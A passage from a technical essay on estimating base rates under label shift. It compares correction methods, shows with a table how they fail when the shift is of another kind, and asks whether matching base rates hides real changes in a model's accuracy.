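For the bank, this is (0.103 − 0.03)/0.37, or 19.8%, which is correct. Lipton and colleagues generalise the method to any number of outcomes and prove that it works even with an inaccurate model, provided its predictions carry some information about each outcome. The majority-class predictor fails this condition because its TPR and false positive rate are equal, so the formula divides by zero.

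The other common approach, expectation maximisation, starts with the old base rate as its estimate. It corrects every predicted probability for the current estimate, averages the corrected probabilities to get a new one, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports better results with a newer method, tested only on images.

All of these methods assume label shift. If only the mix of people has changed, it is better to average the model's original probabilities. The graduate example shows what happens when the assumption is wrong. The true base rate falls from 50% to 30% in every row.

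| What changed | Corrected count | Average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 30% | 45% |
| Only the mix of people (region A) | −33% | 30% |
| Only the link between features and outcome (region B) | 50% | 50% |

The corrected count is impossible in region A, so the user can at least tell that something is wrong. Region B is worse because its features look exactly as they did in training, so no method that uses only features could detect the fall.

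González and colleagues tested six methods on artificially created shifts and found none that worked for every kind. Choosing the right method requires knowing the kind of shift, which *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes as generally difficult or impossible to identify without outcomes. Estimating accuracy directly does not avoid this problem. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that a perfect method for estimating the base rate could be turned into one for estimating accuracy, and the reverse. A small random sample of outcomes from the new population is usually more reliable. With 400 outcomes, the bank could estimate its new subscription rate to within about four percentage points, whatever kind of shift had occurred.

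### Does matching remove part of the real shift?

One objection to matching base rates is that the model will face the new base rate in use. The bank has more willing customers in autumn, so the accuracy it sees then will be the unmatched figure. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancerous changes in the oesophagus, cites work that treats a changed disease rate as a practical problem in its own right, because it affects how to recalibrate probabilities, where to set the threshold and how to measure performance.

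The objection is right about choosing a model to use. Suppose that in every month, one model correctly classifies 40% of subscribers and 97% of other customers, while another correctly classifies 60% and 93%. The first is more accurate at the training base rate (90.5% to 89.3%), but the second is more accurate in the held-out months (86.5% to 85.7%). A bank that wanted the more accurate model for autumn would choose the wrong one if it relied on matched scores.

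But the unmatched gaps are a poor guide to robustness. They are 4.8 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, which makes the second look more robust, although both models still recognise each kind of customer as well as before. After matching, both gaps are zero. The matched score shows whether a model still recognises each outcome as well as before, but readers who want to know how accurate it will be in the new population need the unmatched score. They can calculate either one if a study reports TPR, TNR and both base rates.
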